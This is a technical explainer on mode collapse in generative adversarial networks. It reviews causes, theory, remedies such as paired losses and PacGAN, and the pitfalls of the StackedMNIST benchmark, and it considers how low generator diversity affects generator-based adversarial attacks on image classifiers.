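# Low diversity in generative adversarial networks and its effect on attacks against classifiers

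## GANs, mode collapse and adversarial examples

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that learns from real examples, usually images, to produce new ones that resemble them. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. GANs have long tended to produce samples that vary less than the data they learned from. Security researchers also use GANs to find or make images that a classifier gets wrong, and it isn't obvious how much this weakness matters for that purpose. A GAN that can produce only a few kinds of image may still find a classifier's mistake, but it may find the same one every time.

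### How a GAN learns

A GAN consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code z, into a sample, such as an image. The code comes from a simple fixed distribution, such as a bell curve for each number. In the basic design, all variety in the output comes from z, because the same code always gives the same image. The discriminator, D, takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real rather than generated. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, with each side improving because the other does.

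One formula, the minimax objective, covers both networks:

$$\min_G \, \max_D \, V, \qquad V = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\log D(x)]}_{\text{real images}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]}_{\text{generated images}}$$

The symbol E stands for an average, taken over real images x in the first term and over latent codes z in the second. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, V is at most zero, and it approaches zero when D gives real images scores near 1 and generated images scores near 0. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. G appears only in the second term, so the generator can lower V only by producing images that the discriminator scores as real.

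A round of training begins with a small batch of real images and a batch of random latent codes, which the generator turns into images. The training program runs both batches through the discriminator and adjusts the discriminator's parameters slightly to raise the scores of the real images and lower those of the generated ones. It then generates images from fresh codes, calculates how each of the generator's parameters affects their scores, and adjusts those parameters slightly to raise the scores. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator updates per generator update, but used one in their own experiments because it required the least computation. They also suggested changing the generator's objective. Early in training, the samples are so crude that D scores them near 0, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat and gives the generator only a weak training signal. Maximising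 log D(G(z)) instead gives a much stronger signal and does not change the end point of training.

In theory that end point leaves no room for missing variety. Write p_data(x) for the probability density of the real data at x, and p_g(x) for that of the generator. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives V = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data ‖ p_g), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that equals zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore reaches the minimum, −log 4, only by matching the data distribution exactly, and D then returns ½ for every image. But the proof assumes that the discriminator is optimal at every step and that training can change p_g directly. Real training changes the parameters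 of finite networks instead, so the guarantee no longer holds. The generated images can then lack variety because of the discriminator's feedback or the generator's mapping from codes to images.

### Mode collapse and its two forms

Real data come in clusters of similar points, called modes. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, each of the ten digits is a mode, though one could also count 7s with a crossbar and 7s without one as separate modes. The support of a distribution is the set of samples it can produce. Fidelity is how realistic individual samples are, and diversity is how much of the data's variety the samples reproduce together. A generator that only produces copies of one realistic 7 has high fidelity but almost no diversity.

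Mode collapse is the general term for a generator producing less variety than the data contain, and Barsha and Eberle (2025) use it this way in *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*. It takes two forms. In mode dropping, whole modes are missing or nearly missing, as when a generator of handwritten digits produces no 7s. In intra-mode collapse, the generator produces 7s, but they all look alike. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (2021) makes the same distinction, between a digit that never appears and one that appears in only a few writing styles.

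Fixing one form of mode collapse, in which the generator misses whole clusters of the data, can leave another, in which its samples within a cluster are too alike. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, trained small GANs on several separate clusters of points in a plane. A standard GAN missed some of the clusters. When they added a gradient penalty, which stops the discriminator's scores from changing too steeply, the generator reached the missing clusters but packed its samples tightly inside each one, a failure that is hard to see at a coarse scale.

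Total collapse, with one image for every code, is rare. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, described partial collapse as the common case, in which many images share a colour scheme or a texture, or show the same dog from different angles. The 2014 paper that introduced GANs warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator that trains for too long against an outdated discriminator maps too many values of z to the same output. According to *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), the later name, "mode collapse", comes from generators that should learn a distribution with many modes but output only a few of them.

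Authors use these names inconsistently. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) treats "mode drop" and "collapse" as synonyms. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, call them technically distinct but then use them interchangeably for any generator whose support fails to cover the support of the data. Lin and colleagues prefer "many-to-one collapse" for intra-mode collapse. The term "mode collapse" is also used outside GANs, as in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025). Because usage varies, a claim to have fixed mode collapse may mean only that the generator now produces all ten digits, whether or not its images of each digit vary.

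Diffusion models, which produce a sample by removing noise in many small steps, overtook GANs in image generation around 2021, when Dhariwal and Nichol reported better image quality than the best GANs and better coverage of the data in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), industry still uses GANs where speed or fine control through the latent code matters most, since a GAN needs only a single pass through the network. But GANs face competition there too. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) describes extensive research on single-pass generators, most of it built on diffusion and the related technique of flow matching. Mode collapse is still the main worry for people who train GANs, according to *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026). Much of the work on attacking classifiers with generators dates from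 when GANs were the obvious choice.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err, though a person would label it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x that the classifier f labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest total change r such that f(x + r) = l. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set as an ostrich.

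In the same study, the classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right under random noise so heavy that people could barely read them. It got none of the adversarial versions right, although those changes were far smaller, so general fragility doesn't explain the result. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) define adversarial examples as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes, not random ones, that make the classifier give a wrong answer, often with high confidence.

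A perturbation attack follows this recipe. It adds a change to a real input and keeps the change under a fixed bound, for instance a limit ε on how far any pixel may move. The bound does useful work for the researcher, because a small enough change leaves the true label as it was and nobody has to ask a person what the new image shows. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the bound. Let o(x) be the label that people would give to x, and let O be the set of images realistic enough for people to label. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any member of

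$$\{x \in O : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

A perturbation-based example x must also lie within distance ε of a test image that has the same true label and that f classifies correctly. Every perturbation-based example is therefore also an unrestricted one, but the reverse doesn't hold. Song and colleagues gave the example of a stop sign. One attacker puts stickers on an existing sign, while another makes a new sign, with a different font or a smaller size, that drivers still recognise but the classifier does not. The definition of an unrestricted example also includes ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Somebody must check what each unrestricted example shows, which the distance bound had made unnecessary. Song and colleagues had five paid workers label each image and used the majority label.

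Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, and often can only send inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two. NIST argues that white-box attacks are worth studying, even though such access sounds unrealistic, because they test a system against the worst case.

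Black-box attackers, who cannot see inside the target classifier, can rely on transfer, the success of an adversarial example against a model it was not made for. Szegedy and colleagues found that transfer varied widely between six digit classifiers. Examples that always fooled the classifier they were made for produced error rates from 2% to 87% on the others. The highest rate was between two simple linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting. An attacker who relies on transfer typically trains a substitute model to imitate the target using the target's answers, attacks the substitute with full access, and then tries the resulting examples on the target.

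Generators enter this work in three ways:

- An attacker can search the latent codes of a trained GAN for images that the target classifier gets wrong, as Song and colleagues did.
- An attacker can train a generator to take in a real image and output a perturbation for it, the method that Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, named AdvGAN.
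- An attacker without any real data can train a generator to supply the inputs for training a substitute model, as in *DaST* (2020) and, more recently, *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025).

### One error or many

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attack samples that the target classifier gets wrong, but authors count it differently. Xiao and colleagues count the perturbed images that the classifier mislabels. Song and colleagues search until the classifier gets every image wrong, then count the share of those images that people still assign to the intended class. Their rate was 88.8% against one defence that had a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. Neither rate measures whether the successes differ from one another, so a generator that produced a thousand near-copies of a single misclassified 7 would score 100%.

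An attacker who needs only one adversarial image can tolerate mode collapse. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders submit classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. The classifier may abstain when unsure, and attackers may submit any image that human judges unanimously recognise as one or the other. Under the rules, "even one confident error will result in a broken defense". Goodfellow had observed that mode collapse often limits GANs to tasks that need only a small number of distinct outputs, and breaking a classifier once is such a task. But the contest also required every new defence to withstand all the adversarial images submitted before it, so an attacker who can find only one image could not use it to break later defences.

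Other people need many different errors from the start. A tester wants to find every failure region of a classifier, meaning every set of similar inputs on which it makes the same error. A developer who retrains a classifier on adversarial examples needs examples of more than one weakness. A substitute model has to agree with its target across the whole range of inputs, including those the generator rarely produces.

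Low diversity is usually a bigger obstacle to finding all of a classifier's failure regions than to finding one. If a random sample from the generator lands in a given failure region with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent samples lands there is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, 3,000 samples give a 95% chance. If intra-mode collapse has made the relevant kind of 7 a thousand times rarer, the same chance takes about three million samples, and if the generator never produces that kind of 7, no number of samples is enough. Someone who needs only one error can use whichever failure region is easiest to hit, but the number of samples needed to find all the regions depends on the rarest. Low diversity can prevent someone from finding even one error if every failure region lies in the part of the data that the generator has lost.

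Attackers seldom sample latent codes at random. Searching the codes for images that the classifier gets wrong can find one in far fewer tries, but it can't reach an image that no code produces. The search can also reduce variety, even when the generator's output is varied. Song and colleagues added a term to their objective that keeps each search near its random starting code, and warned that without it the search might always converge to the same example for each class.

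## How the discriminator's feedback allows modes to be dropped

A generator receives no training data. It learns about the data only through the discriminator's scores, as Goodfellow pointed out in the 2016 tutorial. Each score is for one image and doesn't depend on what the generator made from other latent codes. If a generator trained on images of digits turns a thousand codes into the same convincing 7, every copy gets the high score that a single 7 would have got, and that round of feedback doesn't reflect the absence of the other nine digits. Missing modes affect the generator only once the discriminator has adapted to them.

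### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Suppose the discriminator stops learning and only the generator continues. Only the second term of the minimax objective then matters, the average over generated images:

$$\int p_g(x)\,\log(1 - D(x))\,dx$$

The generator's loss is an average over the images it produces. Its best reply to a fixed discriminator, meaning the choice that minimises this loss, is therefore to turn every code into the image with the highest score. If several images tie for the highest score, producing only one of them gives the same loss as producing any mixture of them. The same holds for the alternative objective, log D(G(z)).

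Take data with two modes, A and B, each holding half the images. Let q be the share of generated images in A, with the rest in B. The best discriminator gives the scores D(A) = 0.5/(0.5 + q) and D(B) = 0.5/(1.5 − q). If the generator starts at q = 0.9, the scores are 0.36 for A and 0.83 for B, so it does best by moving everything to B. Once the discriminator adapts, B's score drops to 0.33 and A's rises to 1. The generator then moves everything to A, the scores swap, and the cycle repeats forever. At q = 0.5 both scores are 0.5, so every split does equally well against them and the generator has no reason to either move or stay.

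The guarantee that a GAN ends up matching the data depends on the order of the two operations in min over G, max over D. In that order, the discriminator adapts fully to each candidate generator before the candidates are compared. An even split then gives V = −1.39 and a generator that uses only A gives −0.95, which is worse because the generator minimizes V. Goodfellow's tutorial considers the reverse order, max over D, min over G, in which the generator responds to a fixed discriminator and its best response is a single point. In the two-mode example, the best discriminator for the reversed problem scores both modes ½, and against it the collapsed generator also gets −1.39. Real training alternates small steps of both networks, so it follows neither order. Goodfellow judged that people hope it will behave like the first order but that it often behaves like the second.

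*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz et al., 2016) showed the cycle in a small experiment on data that formed eight clusters arranged in a circle. A plain GAN's generator moved around the circle, placing substantial probability on only one cluster at a time, and never settled. Metz and colleagues then "unrolled" the discriminator, so that each generator update took into account how the discriminator would respond over its next ten updates. The generator then quickly spread over all eight clusters. According to Goodfellow, a full response takes tens of thousands of discriminator updates, but looking ahead by ten or fewer noticeably reduces mode dropping. This improvement is good evidence for the best-reply account, because unrolling changes little except whether the generator's update allows for the discriminator's response.

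Not every plain GAN rotates through the modes, though. In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) trained one with different networks on a similar ring. Over ten runs, the generator covered an average of 6.3 of the eight clusters at once.

The cycle also requires the discriminator to raise its score for A again after the generator stops producing images from A. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old ability when it trains only on new material. Once all generated images are in B, the discriminator's batches contain no generated images from A to keep that mode's score low. If the batches also included earlier images, so that half the generated images came from each mode, the best score for both modes would be ½ and the generator would gain nothing by returning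 to A. The paper reports that a training procedure that accounts for forgetting improves GANs with little extra computation.

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found that the discriminator forgets even though the real data never change, because the generated images do. The more the generator's output shifts between stages of training, the more the discriminator forgets. In GANs that converged well, the discriminator's score peaked at each real training image and stayed high over a wide area around it. Forgetting prevents these wide peaks from forming. Thanh-Tung and Tran describe forgetting and mode collapse as interrelated. Each plausibly contributes to the other, since a collapsed generator gives the discriminator a narrower set of examples to learn from.

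### The choice of divergence

Another explanation looks at the quantity that training minimises. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and its value depends on their order:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g) = \int p_{\text{data}} \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_g}\,dx, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) = \int p_g \log\frac{p_g}{p_{\text{data}}}\,dx$$

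The forward KL, on the left, averages over real data and becomes infinite if the generator gives zero probability to any part of them. The reverse KL, on the right, averages over generated data. It becomes infinite if the generator makes images that never occur in the data, but it rises only a little when the generator omits some of the data. If a generator loses a share s of the data and reproduces the rest in the right proportions, the reverse KL is −log(1 − s), which is 0.69 when half the data are lost and only 0.01 when a hundredth are. The generator can therefore drop a rare kind of image with almost no increase in the reverse KL, which makes it harder to use the generator to find a classifier's rarer errors.

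Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, connected this to the loss that Goodfellow and colleagues had recommended for its stronger training signal, in which the generator minimises −log D. One can split that loss in two:

$$-\log D = -\log\frac{D}{1-D} \;-\; \log(1-D)$$

When the discriminator is the best possible one for the current generator, D/(1 − D) equals p_data/p_g, and the first part contributes the gradient of the reverse KL. The second part contributes the gradient of twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence with its sign flipped. Together they give

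$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\nabla \log D^*(G(z))\big] = \nabla\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})\big]$$

The Jensen–Shannon term has a minus sign, so it pushes the generator away from the data, which Arjovsky and Bottou thought looked like a fault. Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, they argued that subtracting it should not change the asymmetry of the reverse KL. Subtracting it also reduces the penalty for omissions, from 0.69 to 0.26 for a generator that has lost half the data. On this account, the asymmetry of the reverse KL explains both why GANs produce realistic samples and why they drop modes.

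The derivation assumes an optimal discriminator and two distributions that overlap, and other results in the same paper make the second assumption doubtful. A latent code usually has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels, so the generated images occupy only a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. Real images probably do too. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a discriminator can almost always separate two such sheets perfectly. Both KL divergences are then infinite, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum, however close the sheets are. To test this, they trained a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze its generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. Training a real GAN therefore can't simply be gradient descent on the quantity in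 the formula, since that quantity is not finite when the sheets can be separated perfectly.

Goodfellow had already given two reasons to doubt that the choice of divergence is the main cause. First, researchers had trained GANs to minimise an approximation of the forward KL, which penalises omissions heavily, and these GANs still produced few modes. Second, the reverse KL doesn't inherently favour few modes. If the data form two bell curves, minimising the reverse KL makes a model that can produce only one curve settle on one of the two, but a model that can produce both would cover both. GANs often produce fewer modes than their networks could represent, which minimising a divergence in this family would not cause. Goodfellow concluded that the cause was a defect in the training procedure.

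### What a discriminator of limited size cannot detect

Even a discriminator that trains perfectly may be too small to notice what is missing. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, considered all the discriminators that one network design with p adjustable parameters can represent. They defined the "neural net distance" between two distributions by how well the best of those discriminators can tell them apart. Now draw m random images from the real distribution and build a generator that only ever replays those m images. The distance between its output and the full distribution is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − exp(−p), as soon as

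$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here c is a universal constant, Δ bounds the size of the loss, and L and L_φ bound how steeply the discriminator's output and the loss can change. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a support of p/ε² images is enough.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any fixed discriminator, the average score over a large random sample of images is close to the average over all images. A network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators, so a somewhat larger sample makes the averages close for all of them at once. No discriminator of that size can then distinguish the replayed images from the full distribution. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the number of parameters.

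The theorem, though often cited as an explanation of mode collapse, can't explain a digit generator that makes no 7s, because p/ε² is too large. One discriminator that Lin, Khetan and colleagues used for images of digits had 4.3 million parameters, so with ε = 0.1 the formula gives roughly 430 million images. A random draw of that size would contain every digit in nearly every style. The theorem matters more for data with an enormous number of modes, and Arora and colleagues noted that this number can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. The formula also gives a sufficient size, not the minimum, so real discriminators may accept far fewer images. Arora and Zhang later looked for direct evidence of small support by searching batches of GAN output for near-duplicates.

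A similar argument shows that the game between the two networks has a near-equilibrium in which the generator wins with limited variety. Arora and colleagues proved that a mixture of about p·log(p/ε)/ε² generators can fool every discriminator with p parameters. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the size of such a mixture grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinct discriminators. It adds that training may not converge to an equilibrium even when one exists.

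Using a bigger discriminator to fix this creates a different problem. If the discriminator can be any function that doesn't change too steeply, it measures the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Arora and colleagues showed that in high dimensions a realistic number of samples gives a badly wrong estimate of that distance. Two sets of samples from the same bell-shaped distribution look far apart, so even a perfect generator would appear to fail.

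In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) avoided both problems by using discriminators that need to detect only the failures a particular family of generators can produce. Their condition, called restricted approximability, requires the distance measured by the discriminators, W_F, to bound the true Wasserstein distance W₁ from above and below for every generator in the family. For generators that are invertible neural networks, they designed discriminators with one extra layer and proved that W_F lies between the square of W₁ and W₁ itself, up to factors that depend on the setting. If W_F is small, W₁ must be small too, so the generator can't have dropped a significant part of the data. The replaying generator of Arora and colleagues is not a counterexample, because an invertible network can't restrict its output to a finite list of images.

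Most of these guarantees assume that some generator in the family can reproduce the data exactly, and nobody knows whether that holds for photographs. Bai and colleagues also noted that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a real GAN's output from the data, as Arjovsky and Bottou's new discriminator did. In such cases the discriminator is large enough to detect the difference, but training has failed to remove it. Bai and colleagues conjectured that the lack of diversity in practice comes from poor optimisation, not from too few samples or parameters.

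### One decision boundary for all samples

In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) explain how optimisation can get stuck. In theory, the standard GAN loss has no suboptimal local minima because it is convex in the generator's distribution, so shifting probability from mode A to mode B a little at a time improves the loss all the way. But training can only move individual samples, and a sample moving from A to B has to cross a region with no real data.

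Their smallest case has two real points, x₁ and x₂, and two generated points, y₁ and y₂. The table gives the loss they calculated for each arrangement after the discriminator has fully adapted, using the standard loss and an alternative, the paired loss. Lower values are better for the generator.

| Position of the generated points | Standard loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
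| One on a real point, the other on none | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| One on each real point | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The third row is mode collapse. Under the standard loss, the best discriminator gives x₁ a score of ⅓, because one real and two generated points are there, and gives x₂ a score of 1. The loss is then ¼(log ⅓ + 2 log ⅔) = −0.48. To reach the last row, one generated point has to leave x₁ and cross empty space, which raises the loss to −0.35, so the collapsed state is a local minimum.

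With n distinct real points and n generated ones, there are nⁿ ways to put each generated point on a real point, and only n! of them use every real point once. Sun and colleagues proved that all the others are bad local minima, which makes almost ten billion for ten real points. The result covers the original loss and two common variants, the hinge and least-squares losses. The count is a poor measure of severity, because a state that misses one real point in ten counts the same as one that misses nine.

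Sun and colleagues blame the use of a single decision boundary. Training moves the generated points just far enough to cross it, the discriminator shifts it to separate them again, and the whole contest can go on near x₁ while x₂ plays no part. Their remedy is to compare each generated point with a real partner. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had already proposed such a loss, the relativistic pairing loss. If f is the discriminator's raw score, the discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

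$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(f(y_i)-f(x_i)\big)}$$

In the collapsed state, y₁ sits on its partner x₁, and that pair contributes −½ log 2 = −0.35 to the loss. The other pair contributes nothing, because the discriminator can score x₂ arbitrarily far above y₂. So y₂ can move from x₁ to x₂ without raising the loss. The −0.35 in the second row of the table applies only when the matched point sits on its own partner; otherwise the paired loss there is 0. Sun and colleagues proved that, for any number of points in any arrangement, some path leads to the best solution without the loss ever rising.

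The proof shows that a path exists, but training may not follow it, because the proof assumes a discriminator that can be any continuous function and adapts fully at every step. No real network does this. For a fixed discriminator, the paired loss still rewards each generated image only for scoring higher, so the generator's best response is still to produce the same single point as before. In experiments on synthetic data, Sun and colleagues found that the predicted trap slowed training with the standard loss, and that the paired loss did better when the networks were relatively narrow.

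### Testing the paired loss

Huang and colleagues built a GAN called R3GAN on the paired loss and ran the most direct test of it. They first proved that the loss on its own doesn't always converge. They therefore added two gradient penalties, R₁ at real images and R₂ at generated ones:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2$$

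The test used StackedMNIST, a benchmark with a known number of modes. Each image consists of three random MNIST digits, one in each colour channel, so there are 1,000 possible combinations, all about equally common. A classifier trained on MNIST identifies the digits in each generated image, and the score is the number of different combinations that appear. Researchers usually also report the reverse KL divergence between the distribution of generated combinations and a uniform distribution, which is 0 when all combinations are equally frequent.

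Huang and colleagues kept the same small networks and changed only the loss and the penalties. With both penalties, the generator trained with the classic loss covered 693 of the 1,000 modes with a reverse KL of 0.93, and the one trained with the paired loss covered all 1,000 with a reverse KL of 0.08. A generator spread evenly over 693 modes would have a reverse KL of 0.37, so the one trained with the classic loss also covered its modes unevenly. With R₁ alone, training diverged early under either loss. In theory, one penalty is enough near the solution, but Huang and colleagues point out that a GAN is far from the solution early in training, and that a penalty at real images does little to restrain the discriminator at generated ones.

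The two runs with both penalties differed only in their loss, so that comparison is strong evidence that the loss itself can cause modes to disappear. However, it used one small network and one artificial dataset, and the table gives a single number for each setting. Training with the paired loss also diverged without R₂, so that loss alone does not ensure stable training.

### Showing the discriminator several samples at once

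PacGAN changes the discriminator's input rather than the loss. Lin, Khetan and colleagues "packed" m images together, either all real or all generated, and had the discriminator give each pack one score. The discriminator can't judge variety from a single image of a 7, but a pack of four identical 7s suggests that the images are generated. Only the first layer of the network needs to grow. In one experiment, packing four images raised the discriminator's parameter count from 4,310,401 to 4,324,801.

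Packing lets the discriminator score several images together, so collapse need not be the generator's best reply. In the example with modes A and B, a discriminator that receives pairs can give its highest score to mixed pairs, which have one image from each mode. If a share q of the generated images is in A, mixed pairs make up 2q(1 − q) of all pairs. This share is largest at q = ½, so the generator's best reply to such a discriminator is an even split.

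Lin, Khetan and colleagues also gave mode collapse a formal definition. A generator Q shows (ε, δ)-mode collapse relative to the data P if some set of images S contains at least a share δ of the data (P(S) ≥ δ) but at most a share ε of the generator's output (Q(S) ≤ ε). They used this definition to compare two generators for data spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first never produces anything below 0.2 and spreads its output evenly over the rest. The second covers the whole range but gives the lower half 30% of its output instead of 50%. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data, which means that the probability of any set of values differs by at most 0.2 between the generator and the data. A discriminator that minimises its error rate on single samples reaches the same error rate against both generators, so that rate doesn't show which one is worse.

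A discriminator that sees samples in packs can tell the two generators apart. With packs of two, the distance from the data grows to 0.36 for the generator with the gap but only 0.24 for the uneven one. With packs of four, it grows to 0.59 and 0.34. Lin, Khetan and colleagues proved more generally that, among generators equally far from the data on single samples, the distance grows faster with packing for those with strong mode collapse. The proof assumes that the discriminator can be any function.

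The experimental results match the theory, at least in direction. On 25 clusters arranged in a grid, a plain GAN covered 17.3 on average, compared with 23.8 for packs of two and 24.8 for packs of four. On StackedMNIST, a DCGAN covered 78.9 modes without packing and all 1,000 in each of ten runs with packs of two. When Lin, Khetan and colleagues shrank the discriminator to a quarter of the generator's size, coverage rose from 78.5 modes without packing to only 484.5 with packs of two and 667.4 with packs of four. The extra parameters that packing adds probably don't explain the gains, since changing the discriminator's size made little difference on the grid data, although those results were noisy.

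Before packing, minibatch features also let the discriminator compare samples. They tell it how close an image is to others in its batch. Goodfellow recommended them in his tutorial but warned that small changes to their definition can badly hurt performance. In the StackedMNIST comparison by Lin, Khetan and colleagues, a GAN using this method produced only 24.5 modes, fewer than the plain DCGAN. With smaller networks, it produced 264.1, more than three times as many as the plain DCGAN in that setting.

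### What the StackedMNIST scores are worth

Published scores on StackedMNIST rose from about a tenth of the modes to all of them over roughly a decade. The figures below come from the comparison in Huang and colleagues' paper.

| Model | Distinguishing feature | Modes found (of 1,000) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Early convolutional GAN | 99 | 3.40 |
| VEEGAN | Extra network that maps images back to codes | 150 | 2.95 |
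| StyleGAN2 | Widely used generator of high-quality images | 940 | 0.42 |
| WGAN-GP | Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty | 959 | 0.73 |
| PacGAN | Discriminator that scores several images together | 992 | 0.28 |
| PresGAN | Noise added to the generator's output | 1,000 | 0.12 |
| DDGAN | Hybrid of a GAN and a diffusion model | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| R3GAN | Paired loss with two gradient penalties | 1,000 | 0.029 |

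Simple GANs sometimes learn all the modes, so this table does not show steady progress against mode collapse. In *AdaGAN*, Tolstikhin, Gelly and colleagues (2017) tried to reproduce the loss of modes on the three-digit data, but simple GANs generated all 1,000 numbers. DCGAN's published score at the time was 99. According to Lin, Khetan and colleagues, the work on unrolled GANs had also found that a regular GAN learns all the modes if its discriminator is large enough.

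The same kind of model can find very different numbers of modes in different setups. Lin, Khetan and colleagues' DCGAN found about 79 modes in one setup and 488 in another, where the discriminator was half the generator's size. In their experiments, a small network with the WGAN-GP loss found 314, compared with 959 in the table. The table lists 992 for PacGAN, while the original paper reports 1,000. Researchers who want to show that a method reduces mode collapse also have reason to choose a setup where the collapse is obvious. *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) adopts PacGAN's version of the DCGAN network, citing as a reason that it shows mode collapse better. Only comparisons within one setup, such as Huang and colleagues' 693 against 1,000, are much use for judging a method.

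A GAN can also get a perfect score with poor output. Tolstikhin and colleagues found that some small GANs produced digits so bad that the classifier labelled them more or less at random, and random labels cover all 1,000 combinations. A mode can also be counted even if the generator rarely produces it. Lin, Khetan and colleagues counted modes in 26,000 generated images, about 26 for each combination. A combination generated at a tenth of the correct rate would still appear at least once with a probability of about 93%.

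There are also more than 1,000 modes to find. Tolstikhin and colleagues proposed AdaGAN, which trains a series of generators, each time giving more weight to real images that the earlier generators cover poorly. On ordinary MNIST, the images that gained weight were often digits with a particular type of stroke, which was thin in one round and thick, vertical or diagonal in others. The researchers concluded that MNIST has more than ten modes. Counting digits doesn't detect intra-mode collapse or these differences in stroke.

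R3GAN's results on photographs show that a generator with a full mode count can still miss much of the real data. Huang and colleagues measured recall, the estimated share of real data that lies within the support of the generated distribution. R3GAN's recall was 0.57 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.49 on photographs of faces, where StyleGAN2 had reached 0.43. On small images from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, R3GAN reached 0.59 and many diffusion models reached about 0.63.

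## How the generator's mapping and sampling reduce variety

Even a discriminator that detected every missing image could not restore all the variety, because the generator itself loses some. A generator is a continuous function, so a small enough change to the latent code changes the image only slightly. The codes form a connected space, so one can move gradually from any code to any other, and the generated image changes gradually along the way. In *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) asked whether a picture of a bird could change gradually into a picture of a cat without passing through images that show neither. If not, birds and cats form separate clusters, and a generator that makes both must also make some images that lie between them.

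### Two clusters on a line

In their simplest example, each data point is a single number, −2 or +2, with equal probability. The latent code z is also a single number, drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. A continuous generator that outputs both −2 and +2 must also output every number between them. How often it does so depends on its steepness. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as z. Crossing the gap of width 4 then takes a stretch of codes at least 4/L long, out of a total length of 2, so

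$$\text{share of samples in the gap} \;\ge\; \frac{4/L}{2} = \frac{2}{L}$$

With L below 2, the generator can't produce samples in both clusters. With L = 20, at least 10% of its samples fall in the gap, and lowering that minimum to 1% requires L = 200. The share can't be zero, because the generator is a continuous function and would have to jump from one cluster to the other.

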